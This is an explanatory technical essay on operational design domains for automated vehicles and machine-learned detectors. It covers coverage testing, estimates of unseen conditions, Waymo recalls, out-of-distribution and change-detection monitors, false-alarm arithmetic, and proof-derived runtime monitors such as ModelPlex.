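A test programme that starts from a dry day and changes one condition at a time would find nothing wrong.

Testing every combination would catch this fault, but it is rarely practical. Betz and colleagues use deliberately coarse categories: day or night, three states of the road, fog or no fog, five road types, three mixes of traffic and five speed bands. These still give 2 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 900 combinations. Twenty attributes with three values each would give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* that it provides over half a million trips a week. If half a million trips a week each tested a different combination,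 covering all 3.5 billion would take about 134 years.

Engineers need far fewer tests if they cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and each pair of attributes can take nine pairs of values, which makes 1,710 pairs of values to cover. Each test fixes all twenty attributes, so it covers 190 pairs of values. A test with randomly chosen values has a one in nine chance of covering any particular pair, so some test always covers at least a ninth of the pairs still uncovered. After 64 such tests, the number left is at most 1,710 × (8/9)⁶⁴, which is below one, so none are left. The same argument shows that 274 tests are enough to cover every combination of three values.

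Either programme would include heavy rain at night. But testing every pair of conditions can miss a fault that requires three at once, and testing every triple can miss one that requires four. Each test also tries only one point within a broad category. The example vehicle can stop on gravel from 60 km/h but not from 70, so if both speeds fall in the same category, a test at 60 would miss the failure at 70.

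Testers also have to vary more than the domain. ISO distinguishes an ODD from a scenario, and assigns events, triggers and the behaviour of other road users to the scenario. An ODD can list "pedestrians", but a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van belongs to a scenario. ISO requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD definition to see how much of it they have covered. It also recommends testing across the domain's boundary and outside it, for example by checking that the system does not start there.

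### The domain of a learned component

A component trained on data needs its own operating domain, separate from the system's, because it receives only sensor readings. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous et al., 2024) shows how the two domains fit together in a system that protects sensitive sites, where a radar scans the area and a learned detector looks for drones in camera images. Despite the word "Certified" in its title, the paper describes part of a development process, which follows an aviation standard that was still in draft.

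Domain experts began by writing operational scenarios in ISO 34503's terms. In one scenario, a drone about half a metre across approaches over low buildings from 450 metres away at one metre per second, on a clear winter afternoon in Europe. The developers used such scenarios to derive constraints on the whole system: the drone has two or four rotors and measures between 0.5 and 1 metre, the time is between 6 am and 10 pm, and the lighting ranges from sunny to slightly cloudy.

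The detector takes pixels as input and cannot read any of these constraints directly from them. Belcaid and colleagues therefore wrote a second domain for the learned component, with limits on object size in the image, average brightness, and how fine the background detail may be. Some of these limits translate the system's constraints into image terms, and others come from the component's technical design.

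The two domains have to fit together. If g(c) is the image that the camera produces under conditions c, then

for every c in D: g(c) belongs to the component's domain

The system's operating conditions must be translated into conditions for the detector, or the system could be inside its domain while the detector is outside its own. The translation isn't one to one, because with the same lens, a half-metre drone 400 metres away appears as large as a one-metre drone 800 metres away. A drone of a permitted size can also come so close that its image exceeds the detector's size limit, and another component would then have to take over. Belcaid and colleagues consider running different models for different object sizes.

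The component's domain also specifies how often values should occur, which a plain list of permitted values does not. Drones should appear evenly across the whole image, but in the original training data, 70 per cent of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre. All those positions were permitted, so the data would have passed a range check. But a detector trained on it could learn to associate drones with the centre and miss one entering from the side, which is when an early warning is most useful. Belcaid and colleagues corrected the imbalance partly by cropping images to put the drones in random positions. Their changes more than tripled the amount of data.

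An even spread is a cautious choice. The radar would normally point the camera at the drone, which would put it near the centre, but Belcaid and colleagues didn't want to rely on that.

Developers handle unusual conditions in two ways. Some are edge cases, which developers must deliberately include in training and testing because random sampling would rarely produce them. For a drone detector, one example is a drone painted green to blend in with grass. Developers remove other conditions, called outliers, from the domain. Distant aeroplanes, for example, are hard to tell from drones, but the operator can make them as rare as necessary by not installing the system near airports. The domain then depends on where the system is installed, and someone has to tell the customer about that restriction.

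Belcaid and colleagues judge that the experts' scenarios cover the complete range of conditions, but even the short list of example constraints leaves it unclear whether the detector has to work in the dark. In a European winter it is dark well before 10 pm, and neither "sunny" nor "slightly cloudy" describes the night.

### Two conditions that service exposed

When an automated vehicle has an accident in unusual conditions, it's important to check whether anyone had thought of those conditions beforehand, as two Waymo recalls from 2026 show.

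On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo describes the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles because, in Waymo's words, they "may slow but not stop" when they detect such water on higher-speed roads.

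SAE International had already listed flooded roads in J3016 as a condition that even a Level 5 vehicle need not handle. Waymo's software had also detected the water, but the vehicle did not respond adequately. Waymo doesn't state in the filing whether flooded roads were inside its approved scope of operation. If they were, the scope was too wide, as the example vehicle's was on gravel. If they weren't, the vehicle detected that it was leaving its domain but did too little about it. Adding "flood" to a list would not have stopped the car in either case.

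As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation on the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude further conditions with an elevated risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. The exclusion therefore applies to times and places where flooding is likely, which an operator can identify before the trip. It will also exclude many roads that turn out to be dry, and a burst water main on a clear day could still flood a road that the restrictions leave open.

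An earlier Waymo filing shows the same pattern. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, on 22 September 2025 a Waymo vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

The hand-signal recall is harder to classify. Waymo filed it on 19 November 2026, together with a recall for closed freeway lanes that accompanied a suspension of its freeway service. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. According to the fullest account of the filing, TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, a police officer directing traffic at an intersection on 8 May 2026 signalled a Waymo vehicle to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then hid the officer. The vehicle moved off once the intersection seemed clear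 and collided with another vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction.

Waymo had evidently prepared for police officers directing traffic, since the vehicle obeyed the signal. Vehicles that block the view are routine in any city. The missing case was the sequence, in which an officer gives an order and then disappears from view. A human driver knows that the order still applies. TecnoAndroid's interpretation is that the accident happened because the software kept no memory of the gesture.

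A list of the conditions present at a given moment can't describe this case properly. When the vehicle moved off, its sensors may have shown only an intersection that seemed clear. The relevant event had happened earlier. ISO allows a domain to include durations, such as a limit of two minutes of heavy rain, and a developer could similarly require a signal to remain valid until the officer cancels it. But somebody has to realise that this history matters. In that sense, the hand-signal case is closer than the flood to being a condition that nobody listed, even though every part of it was familiar.

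Waymo restricted driving near likely floods within a day, but took longer to change how its vehicles respond to hand signals. It began sending out updates in mid-September, according to TecnoAndroid, and completed them on 6 November, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. That was six months after the collision. An operator can restrict the domain quickly when it can predict where a condition will occur. Officers can step into almost any intersection, so a similar restriction would be much harder to define.

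### Estimating what is still missing

ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise in road vehicles even when no part has broken, calls dangerous situations that developers haven't yet identified "unknown hazardous scenarios". Nobody can list them, but an operator's records can indicate how often something new will turn up. The usual method is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If N trips have produced n₁ kinds of condition that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next trip brings a kind nobody has yet seen is about

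n₁ / N

Suppose a company has recorded 1,000,000 trips, and 50 kinds of condition (an invented figure) appear exactly once in the record. The chance of meeting a new kind on a given trip is then about 50 in 1,000,000, or one in 20,000. Over the next 500,000 trips, which is a week's service at the volume Waymo reports, the company should expect about 25 encounters with kinds absent from the record.

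The formula works because the next trip should be like one drawn at random from the record. If the 50 kinds occurred on 50 different trips, those are the only trips that contained something no other trip did. The chance that the next trip brings something new is therefore about the same as the chance of drawing one of those 50.

The number of different new kinds will be slightly below 25, because some will turn up more than once. A correction subtracts a term based on n₂, the number of kinds that occurred exactly twice. For a further period that is a fraction s of the original record, the expected number of new kinds is approximately

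n₁s − n₂s²

with smaller terms after that. If 20 kinds occurred twice, half a million more trips should bring about 25 − 5 = 20 new ones.

The calculation assumes that future trips resemble past ones, so the estimate is least reliable just after an expansion, when the company most needs it. If the company expands from Phoenix to a city with snow and trams, the old record is weak evidence of how often its vehicles will meet something new. The same is true if it starts driving the same streets at night, or if other drivers change how they behave around its vehicles.

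The estimate also depends on how staff classify what they see. One company might record every flood as "water on the road", while another separates floods by depth and speed limit. The second will have more conditions recorded only once, and so a higher estimate, even though both fleets have driven through the same water. Conditions that nobody notices don't enter the record. If the example vehicle's owners had always driven slowly on gravel, they might have logged those trips as ordinary.

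Most new kinds will also be harmless. If one encounter in a hundred with a new kind is dangerous, the rate in the example falls to one trip in two million, or one every four weeks at half a million trips a week. But the company can't estimate the dangerous fraction from the singletons. It would have to examine what happened when earlier novelties appeared.

### What kind of completeness engineers can argue for

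Nobody can show that a list contains every condition that will ever matter. The European aviation guidance quoted by Belcaid and colleagues sets a lower standard, defining an operational domain as a specification of "all foreseeable operating conditions". Developers can meet this standard, and others can check it. Developers can show that they gave a value to every attribute in a published taxonomy, consulted people who know the site, tested every pair of values, and recorded how often new conditions still appear.

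However, the conditions that count as foreseeable change over time. After Waymo's filing, every operator of automated vehicles has reason to ask what its vehicles would do at a flooded 40 mph road. A domain that was complete by this standard in March 2026 may not have been by June. ISO allows for such changes by letting authors add attributes, provided they fit them into the hierarchy and supply an objective way to measure them.

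There is a stronger form of completeness for a safety proof, because the proof depends on conditions only through the quantities in its world model. For the example vehicle these are the speed v, the delay t, the deceleration a and the sensor range, which we can call r. The engineers could replace the list of surfaces and weather with a single requirement:

vt + v² / 2a < r

As long as the braking equation holds, this covers gravel, builder's sand and every other surface, including those nobody has thought of. It also excludes heavy rain at night at 50 km/h without anyone having to list that combination, since 34.5 metres is more than 33. Similarly, the component domain in the drone system restricts brightness in the image, whatever caused it.

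However, the new condition is harder to check. A driver can see gravel, but neither a driver nor a camera can directly see that the tyres will allow braking at only 4 metres per second squared, and by the time the vehicle brakes hard enough to measure this limit, it may be too late. A practical domain would probably use both forms, with the inequality for the proof and a restrictive list of surfaces and weather for deciding whether to set off.

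This form of completeness also covers only what the world model includes. A police officer's order to stop, for example, does not affect tyre grip or sensor range. A vehicle could ignore the order and drive into cross traffic while satisfying the inequality throughout and never hitting a stationary obstacle.

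## How does a system notice that conditions have left its domain?

A runtime monitor can check whether conditions have left the domain in two ways. It can compare measured conditions, such as rain, road type and speed, with the declared limits. It can also test whether the sensor data resemble the system's training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Comparing measurements with limits is simpler, but only out-of-distribution detection has a chance of catching a condition that nobody listed.

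### Comparing conditions with declared limits

Engineers first have to express the domain in quantities that sensors can measure. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did this for an automated valet parking system, in which a car drives itself to a free space. They started from hazards, such as a collision with a pedestrian, worked back to the conditions that contribute to them, and divided each condition into numerical bands. Rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm an hour, fog is in the thickest of five grades when visibility is below 60 metres, and a speed of 60 km/h or more counts as high. During operation, a monitor only has to compare the current readings with the permitted bands.

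Setting the limits is harder. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used a decision tree to learn limits from simulated drives. As printed, one of the resulting rules puts a car travelling above 43.79 km/h outside the domain. Another rule, which can apply in the same light and fog, puts a car travelling above 56.64 km/h back inside the domain if the rain is not too heavy. If the fog figures are in metres, as in their table of limits, the rules for heavier rain put poor visibility inside the domain and good visibility outside it. An engineer would have to fix such rules before a monitor could enforce them.

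### Forecasting an exit

If a vehicle reacts only when the rain exceeds its limit, it is already outside its domain. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, therefore propose a monitor that looks ahead. Write G_t for the domain variables at time t, 𝒢 for their permitted values and D_t for all the data collected so far. The monitor repeatedly computes

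Pr(G_{t+k} ∉ 𝒢 | D_t)

which is the probability that conditions will be outside the domain k steps from now. A typical horizon would be ten steps of half a second. It should at least cover the driver's reaction time plus a margin, because the warning may lead to a takeover request. If the probability exceeds a lower threshold, the system issues a standard warning, and if it exceeds a higher one, the warning is critical.

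To compute this probability, the monitor needs a model of how conditions change. For some variables, the model can come from physics. For example, a vehicle's position, speed and acceleration determine whether it is about to leave the mapped area. For others, Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest a random walk plus noise, in which the true value moves by a small random amount at each step and the sensor measures it with some error.

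Suppose a vehicle may drive only in rain below 2.5 mm an hour. The current rate is 1.9, the sensor is exact, and the rate typically changes by 0.1 every half second. Random changes partly cancel out, so the typical change over the ten steps in five seconds is 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32. The limit is 0.6 away, almost twice that, and a normal distribution gives a probability of about 3 per cent that the rate will be over the limit in five seconds. If the threshold is 1 per cent for a standard warning and 10 per cent for a critical one, the system issues a standard warning. At 2.2 mm an hour, the probability is about 17 per cent and the warning becomes critical.

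The formula covers only the end of the five seconds, so it misses conditions that leave the domain and return in between. In a random walk, the probability of crossing the limit at some point is up to twice the probability of being over it at the end, or nearly 6 per cent in the example. A random walk also has no trend, so if the vehicle is driving towards a rain front, the forecast will underestimate the risk until the rain reaches the sensor.

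Ríos Insua and colleagues add a separate warning for surprises, which the system issues when its forecast gave the latest reading a very low probability. This warning can detect a sudden change, but only after it has happened.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

A perception system needs a different kind of check, because nobody can tell it during operation whether there really is a pedestrian ahead. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that monitors therefore have to detect its errors indirectly. A neural network's own confidence, meaning the probability it gives its answer, is an unreliable sign of whether that answer is right. They showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and it assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability of at least 0.95.

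Another approach is to look at the network's internal activations. Developers run the training images through the network and record the output of each neuron in a chosen layer. For a single neuron with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they can measure how unusual a new value x is by its z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

If the values follow a standard normal distribution, about 99.7 per cent lie between −3 and 3, so a monitor could flag anything outside that range.

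Checking each neuron separately misses unusual combinations. Suppose two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A new image gives one a z-score of 2 and the other −2. Each value is unremarkable, but the combination almost never occurs in training. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x and μ are lists of values, one per neuron, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the neurons vary together. The distance is about 8.9 for the unusual image and 2.1 for an image that gives both neurons a z-score of 2. The leverage rule for chemical models applies nearly the same calculation to a model's inputs.

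Developers must still choose a threshold. Benchmarks often set it so that the monitor accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, and count how many unfamiliar images it accepts. *Catalyst* (2026) reports this figure for several scores on six sets of unfamiliar images. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a monitor based on plain confidence misses 58 per cent of the unfamiliar images. The energy score, which uses all of the network's final outputs instead of only the largest, misses 36 per cent, and a newer score called SCALE misses 21 per cent. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the same three scores miss 80, 70 and 48 per cent.

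These averages combine very different results for different kinds of unfamiliar image. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), when an older method called OpenMax is applied to a network trained on CIFAR-10, it misses 23 per cent of handwritten digits but 48 per cent of photographs from CIFAR-100, which look more like the training data.

However, greater similarity to the training data doesn't always make detection harder. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. One test used a network that classifies skin lesions, and the unfamiliar images contained ink marks absent from the training data. The Mahalanobis score was much better at detecting red ink, which resembles the lesions, than black ink. Its AUROC, a measure of how well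 a score separates familiar from unfamiliar images, was 31.5 per cent higher for red. They also recoloured other foreign objects in the images to check that the colour was responsible.

Their explanation is that the formula for the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the training data already vary a lot, and changes in colour tend to lie along those directions. Removing those directions from the calculation reduced the effect for several methods, but a developer can do this only after identifying which directions cause the problem.

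Detector performance also varies in control systems. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, mostly in a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. For a stuck actuator, the best detector was a score based on how common the lander's state was in normal operation. A different detector was best when the lander's dynamics changed, but it had a trade-off with detection delay.

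### Can a system learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

Better scores may not fully solve this problem. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, meaning that with enough training data it reliably gets close to the best possible detector. These inputs are diverse and mostly unavailable in advance, so the algorithm has to learn to detect them without training on most of them.

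Training data alone may not be enough to learn the best detector of unfamiliar conditions. Suppose all the training images have a brightness between 20 and 80. In one city, the unfamiliar conditions are snow scenes with a brightness above 90, so the best detector accepts everything up to 80. In another city, they are wet roads at dusk, with a brightness between 20 and 30, and they are so common that the best detector rejects that range. An algorithm that sees only the training data, which are the same in both cases, must produce the same detector for both cities, so it will fall short of the best in at least one of them. Collecting more of the same data would not help.

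In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of the work, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) give a condition that every learnable case must satisfy and prove that learning is impossible in several settings. They also note that some of the assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice. For example, the two-city problem would disappear if the unfamiliar images were always brighter than 90.

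Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also consider the earlier theory too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learning, where one amount of data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learning, where the amount can depend on the case. Several negative results become positive when only non-uniform learning is required. This is only partly reassuring for a safety argument, because engineers who don't know which case they face also don't know when they have collected enough data.

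### Why the two boundaries differ

A system can leave its declared domain without receiving inputs unlike its training data, and the reverse can also happen. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, using vision-based landing, where a neural network has to find the runway in a camera image. Their operating domain requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft within a cone of permitted positions and angles. The training distribution depends instead on which images were collected. Only about 64 per cent of the 12,212 images in the original training set came from inside the cone, so the team removed the rest before training.

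A third boundary separates the images that the network handles correctly from those it doesn't. A network can find the runway in an image unlike any in its training data and fail on an ordinary one, so Dario and colleagues built three monitors. The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the cone. The familiarity monitor compares each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) with the values in the training images. The behaviour monitor checks whether the network's internal values resemble those it produced for correct detections.

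They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. The table gives the results as percentages of all images.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Familiarity | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Behaviour | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

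Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they catch about half the errors, while each alone catches less than a quarter. They acknowledge that the system would reject too many images to be usable in a safety-critical role.

The result looks weaker when the monitors are compared with random rejection. Together, the three monitors reject 40.8 per cent of the images and catch 9.7 percentage points of errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would catch 8.2. The network is wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images they accept, compared with 20.2 per cent of all images. The behaviour monitor is the most selective, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would.

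But this comparison is not a fair test of the domain monitor, which isn't meant to predict errors. If the aircraft is outside the cone and the network happens to find the runway, the table lists the rejection as a mistake, even though the monitor worked as intended. The figures do show that leaving this domain was a poor predictor of whether the network would fail.

### Detecting a lasting change

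A minute of slightly strange images suggests that conditions have changed, even though one strange image may mean nothing. A sequential change detector accumulates this evidence. The version in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) works like a gambler who bets that conditions are no longer normal.

Before deployment, the developers store a score, such as the classifier's uncertainty, for each of perhaps 1,000 normal images. For each new image, the detector then computes p, the share of stored scores that are no higher than the new one. In normal conditions, p is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of ½. The gambler starts with one unit of money and decides on a bet η before seeing each image. In the simplest version, the image then multiplies the money by

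1 + η(p − ½)

A positive η is a bet that scores have risen, and a negative η is a bet that they have fallen. The detector raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated probability of a false alarm. In normal conditions the bets are fair, and a gambler making fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning one unit into 20. Setting the alarm at 20 therefore limits the probability of a false alarm to 5 per cent, however long the monitor runs.

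Suppose fog makes the classifier so uncertain that p is 0.9 for every image. With η = 1, the money grows by a factor of 1.4 with each image and passes 20 after nine images. If the developers tolerate a false-alarm probability of only 1 per cent, the money has to reach 100, which takes 14 images.

In practice, 1,000 stored scores only approximate normal conditions, so the detector deducts a small charge from every bet to keep the false-alarm limit valid. During a long normal period, these charges can use up most of the gambler's money, which then has to be won back after the change. Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the original unit of money among many gamblers. A new gambler starts betting at each image and holds their share in cash until then, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The shares add up to one, so the limit on false alarms still holds, but later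 starters have smaller shares and need slightly longer to reach the threshold.

The method was tested on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, followed by heavily corrupted versions of such photographs. After 8,000 normal images, it took a median of 51 images to detect the change, compared with 245 for an earlier detector of the same type. At ten images a second, those delays are about five seconds and 25 seconds. At 72 km/h, the example vehicle would travel roughly 100 metres in five seconds, twice its sensor range.

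The false-alarm limit also assumes that the scores are independent. Scores from consecutive frames of a car's camera are not, since an odd building can stay in view for many frames. Using frames further apart would make the assumption more reasonable but would slow detection. The method can also detect a change only if it affects the score.

Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm is a strict requirement for a vehicle that may run for years. The alternative is to require a minimum average time between the start of monitoring and the first false alarm, called the average run length. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that for a long average run length γ, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

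log γ / K

where K measures how much evidence each new observation provides, on average, that conditions have changed. If K is 0.5 and γ is a million images, or about 28 hours at ten images a second, the delay is 28 images. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about five more. But if the change is subtle and K is 0.01, the delay is nearly 1,400 images, or more than two minutes.

### Why most alarms can be false

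Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if domain exits are rare. Suppose a vehicle spends one minute in every 1,000 outside its domain. Its monitor raises an alarm in 99 per cent of those minutes, and in 1 per cent of the minutes inside the domain. The probability that an alarm is real is

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the monitor raises about one real alarm and ten false ones in 1,000 minutes, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. If the rate fell to about 0.1 per cent, about half would be real. At the 5 per cent rate common in image benchmarks, a monitor that checked ten images a second and reacted to every flagged image would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

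How much these false alarms matter depends on what the vehicle does after each one. Slowing down briefly ten times in nearly 17 hours may be acceptable, but stopping in traffic that often probably isn't. A developer could raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then miss more exits from the domain.

Waiting for several suspicious images in a row also reduces false alarms, but it delays the response. Cheng and colleagues describe a car whose perception system misses an object, so the car brakes only after a monitor detects the error. On dry asphalt, the car has 11.4 metres to spare and travels 2 metres between images at ten images a second. It could wait for five more images before braking, but it would hit the obstacle if it waited for a sixth.

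Combining monitors can help. Suppose two monitors each have the error rates above and their errors are independent. If the vehicle reacts only when both raise an alarm, it detects 98 per cent of the minutes outside the domain, and about 91 per cent of these joint alarms are real. If it reacts when either raises an alarm, it misses almost none of those minutes, but only about 5 per cent of alarms are real. Dario and colleagues' system rejects an image when any of its monitors raises an alarm, which partly explains why it rejects so many.

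### When one failure hides both the hazard and the exit

These calculations depend on the errors being independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the example vehicle uses the same camera to look for obstacles and to judge whether the road is dry. On a wet road, which is outside the vehicle's domain, dirt on the lens could hide an obstacle and also make the road look dry, so neither the obstacle detector nor the monitor would react.

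Suppose the camera system misses one in 1,000 obstacles and the monitor misses one in 100 exits from the domain. If the failures are independent, they occur together once in 100,000 encounters outside the domain. But if dirt on the lens causes half of the missed obstacles and always disables the monitor as well, they occur together about once in 2,000 encounters, or 50 times as often.

In their second experiment, Dario and colleagues tested how monitors respond to damaged images by adding blur, fog, noise or excessive brightness to the runway images while leaving the recorded positions and angles unchanged. The domain monitor had no weather data, so it could not detect any of these changes, even fog, which the declared domain excludes.

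The behaviour monitor depended on the same network that was failing. Under the heaviest noise, the network made errors on 81.6 per cent of images, and the monitor caught fewer than 6 per cent of those errors. The familiarity monitor, which looks at the image without using the network, caught all of them by rejecting every image. It was much less effective against moderate frosted-glass blur, where the network made errors on 38.6 per cent of images and the familiarity monitor missed about 85 per cent of those errors.

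A monitor needs a source of information that doesn't fail for the same reason as the component it protects. Cheng and colleagues list several ways to detect perception errors, including comparing with other sensors, using physical knowledge and checking consistency over time. Checking consistency over time won't reveal a lens that stays dirty, because the picture is wrong in the same way throughout. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, isn't affected by dirt on the camera, but fog can impair both. A local weather report or a measurement of wheel slip would be a more independent way to detect a wet road.

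Monitors derived from a proof have the same problem if they share sensors with the system they monitor. A vehicle could then enter a construction zone without detecting either the workers or the closure. Developers can test for this by degrading one sensor at a time and counting how often the system misses the hazard and the monitor also fails to raise an alarm.

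## Can a system check that its proof still fits the world?

A monitor that checks only the declared conditions would miss the example vehicle's weak braking on dry gravel, and out-of-distribution detection might miss it too if the camera images look ordinary. But the speed sensor can show that the vehicle slows down less than its world model allows. A model-compliance monitor compares successive measurements with the model and raises an alarm when they are inconsistent with it, so it can detect the problem even if nobody anticipated gravel.

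### Turning a proof into a runtime check

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such monitors from the model that engineers have proved safe. It applies to hybrid systems, in which a controller makes decisions at separate moments and physical quantities change continuously in between.

The running example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller measures the water level x and sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds. It may drain the tank at up to one litre per second, or fill it at up to (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level. At the maximum fill rate, the tank takes ε seconds to fill, so the controller acts again before it can overflow. The engineers first prove that every run of this model keeps the level between 0 and m.

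It might seem enough to monitor the water level, but by the time the level exceeds m, the tank has already overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer instead check whether the model could have produced the latest change. Write α for one cycle of the model, x, f and t for the earlier measurements of level, flow and time, and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the later ones. The condition is

⟨α⟩ (x = x⁺ and f = f⁺ and t = t⁺)

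which means that at least one run of α leads from the earlier measurements to the later ones.

A computer can't easily evaluate this condition while the tank is operating, because α contains a free choice of flow and a differential equation. A theorem prover therefore simplifies it in advance. It replaces the differential equation with its solution and works through the rest of the model until only arithmetic remains. The prover can't prove these remaining conditions in general, because some pairs of measurements really are impossible in the model, so they become the runtime check:

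−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

Suppose the tank holds at most 10 litres, contains 6, and has a controller that acts every two seconds. If the controller adds one litre per second, the next reading should be 8 litres. A reading of 8.1 violates the second line, so the monitor raises an alarm while the tank is still well below its limit.

The computationally heavy reasoning happens before operation, and the time for each later check grows only linearly with the formula's length. But real sensors and valves are never exact, so a monitor that required exact equality would raise constant alarms. Mitsch and Platzer add permitted ranges for sensor error, clock drift and flow to the model, prove it safe again, and derive a more tolerant monitor.

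### What the theorem promises

ModelPlex's main theorem guarantees that the latest measured state is safe if the engineers have proved the model safe, the system started in a state that the proof covers, and every pair of successive measurements so far has passed the check. Each measured step then matches a possible step of the model, so the whole sequence matches a run that the engineers have proved safe.

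This result alone guarantees little, since a gauge would also show that the tank had not overflowed. But the theorem also shows that the invariant still holds. The invariant is the property that the proof carries from one cycle to the next. For a car, it might be that the car can still stop before the obstacle. If the invariant holds now, the controller's next permitted action is also safe, provided the physics continues to follow the model.

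Two further monitors deal with that next action. A controller monitor checks a command before it reaches the valves and replaces it if the model doesn't permit it. A prediction monitor checks whether the command would keep the system safe until the next cycle even if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount, which the engineers have to supply. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model.

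In a test on a simulated tank, the controller monitor rejected an unsafe flow at four seconds. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an unexpected inflow raised the level slightly faster than the model allowed. The controller monitor could not detect this because the controller's command was permitted, but the model monitor detected it at the next reading, early enough for a fail-safe action to prevent an overflow.

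They also generated controller monitors for models of cars, trains and a ground robot, but did not simulate them. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) went further in *VeriPhy*, turning verified models into executable controllers and monitors and evaluating them on commodity robot hardware.

### When the brakes reveal the problem too late

A correct alarm may still come too late, as another car with invented figures shows. Its world model assumes that full braking gives at least 6 metres per second squared and, to keep the arithmetic short, that the brakes engage at once. From 20 metres per second it should stop within

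20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres

so the proof allows the controller to wait until an obstacle is 34 metres away. On today's road, the brakes give only 3 metres per second squared, and the car needs 67 metres.

The monitor compares speeds every tenth of a second. Under full braking, the speed should fall by at least 0.6 metres per second between readings, but it falls by only 0.3, so the monitor raises an alarm at the first comparison. By then the car has travelled 2 metres. It has 32 metres left and needs almost 65 to stop. It is already braking as hard as it can, and two seconds after it began to brake, it hits the obstacle at 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h.

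The table compares this outcome with two ways of using the same measurement earlier.

| When the car measures its braking | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the emergency stop, from 34 m | 19.7 | 32.0 | 64.7 | Hits the obstacle |
| In a brake test, from 70 m | 19.7 | 68.0 | 64.7 | Stops |
| Earlier on the same road, then slows down | 14.0 | 34.0 | 32.7 | Stops |

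In the second row, the car brakes fully for a tenth of a second while the obstacle is still 70 metres away. If the brakes are weak, the car keeps braking and stops. If they are as strong as modelled, it can release them and wait. In the third row, the car has already detected that its brakes are weak and slowed down before any obstacle appears.

Either test has to demand a lot of grip, because braking gently at 2 metres per second squared shows that the tyres can provide 2, but not whether they could provide 6. Repeated hard braking would be unpleasant for passengers and could be dangerous with another car close behind. A test also covers only the surface under the tyres at that moment, so it can't rule out gravel 20 metres ahead.

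A more pessimistic model, like the one suggested for gravel, provides a safety margin without any test. If it assumes a braking deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared, the car always starts braking at 67 metres, so its sensors must have at least that range.

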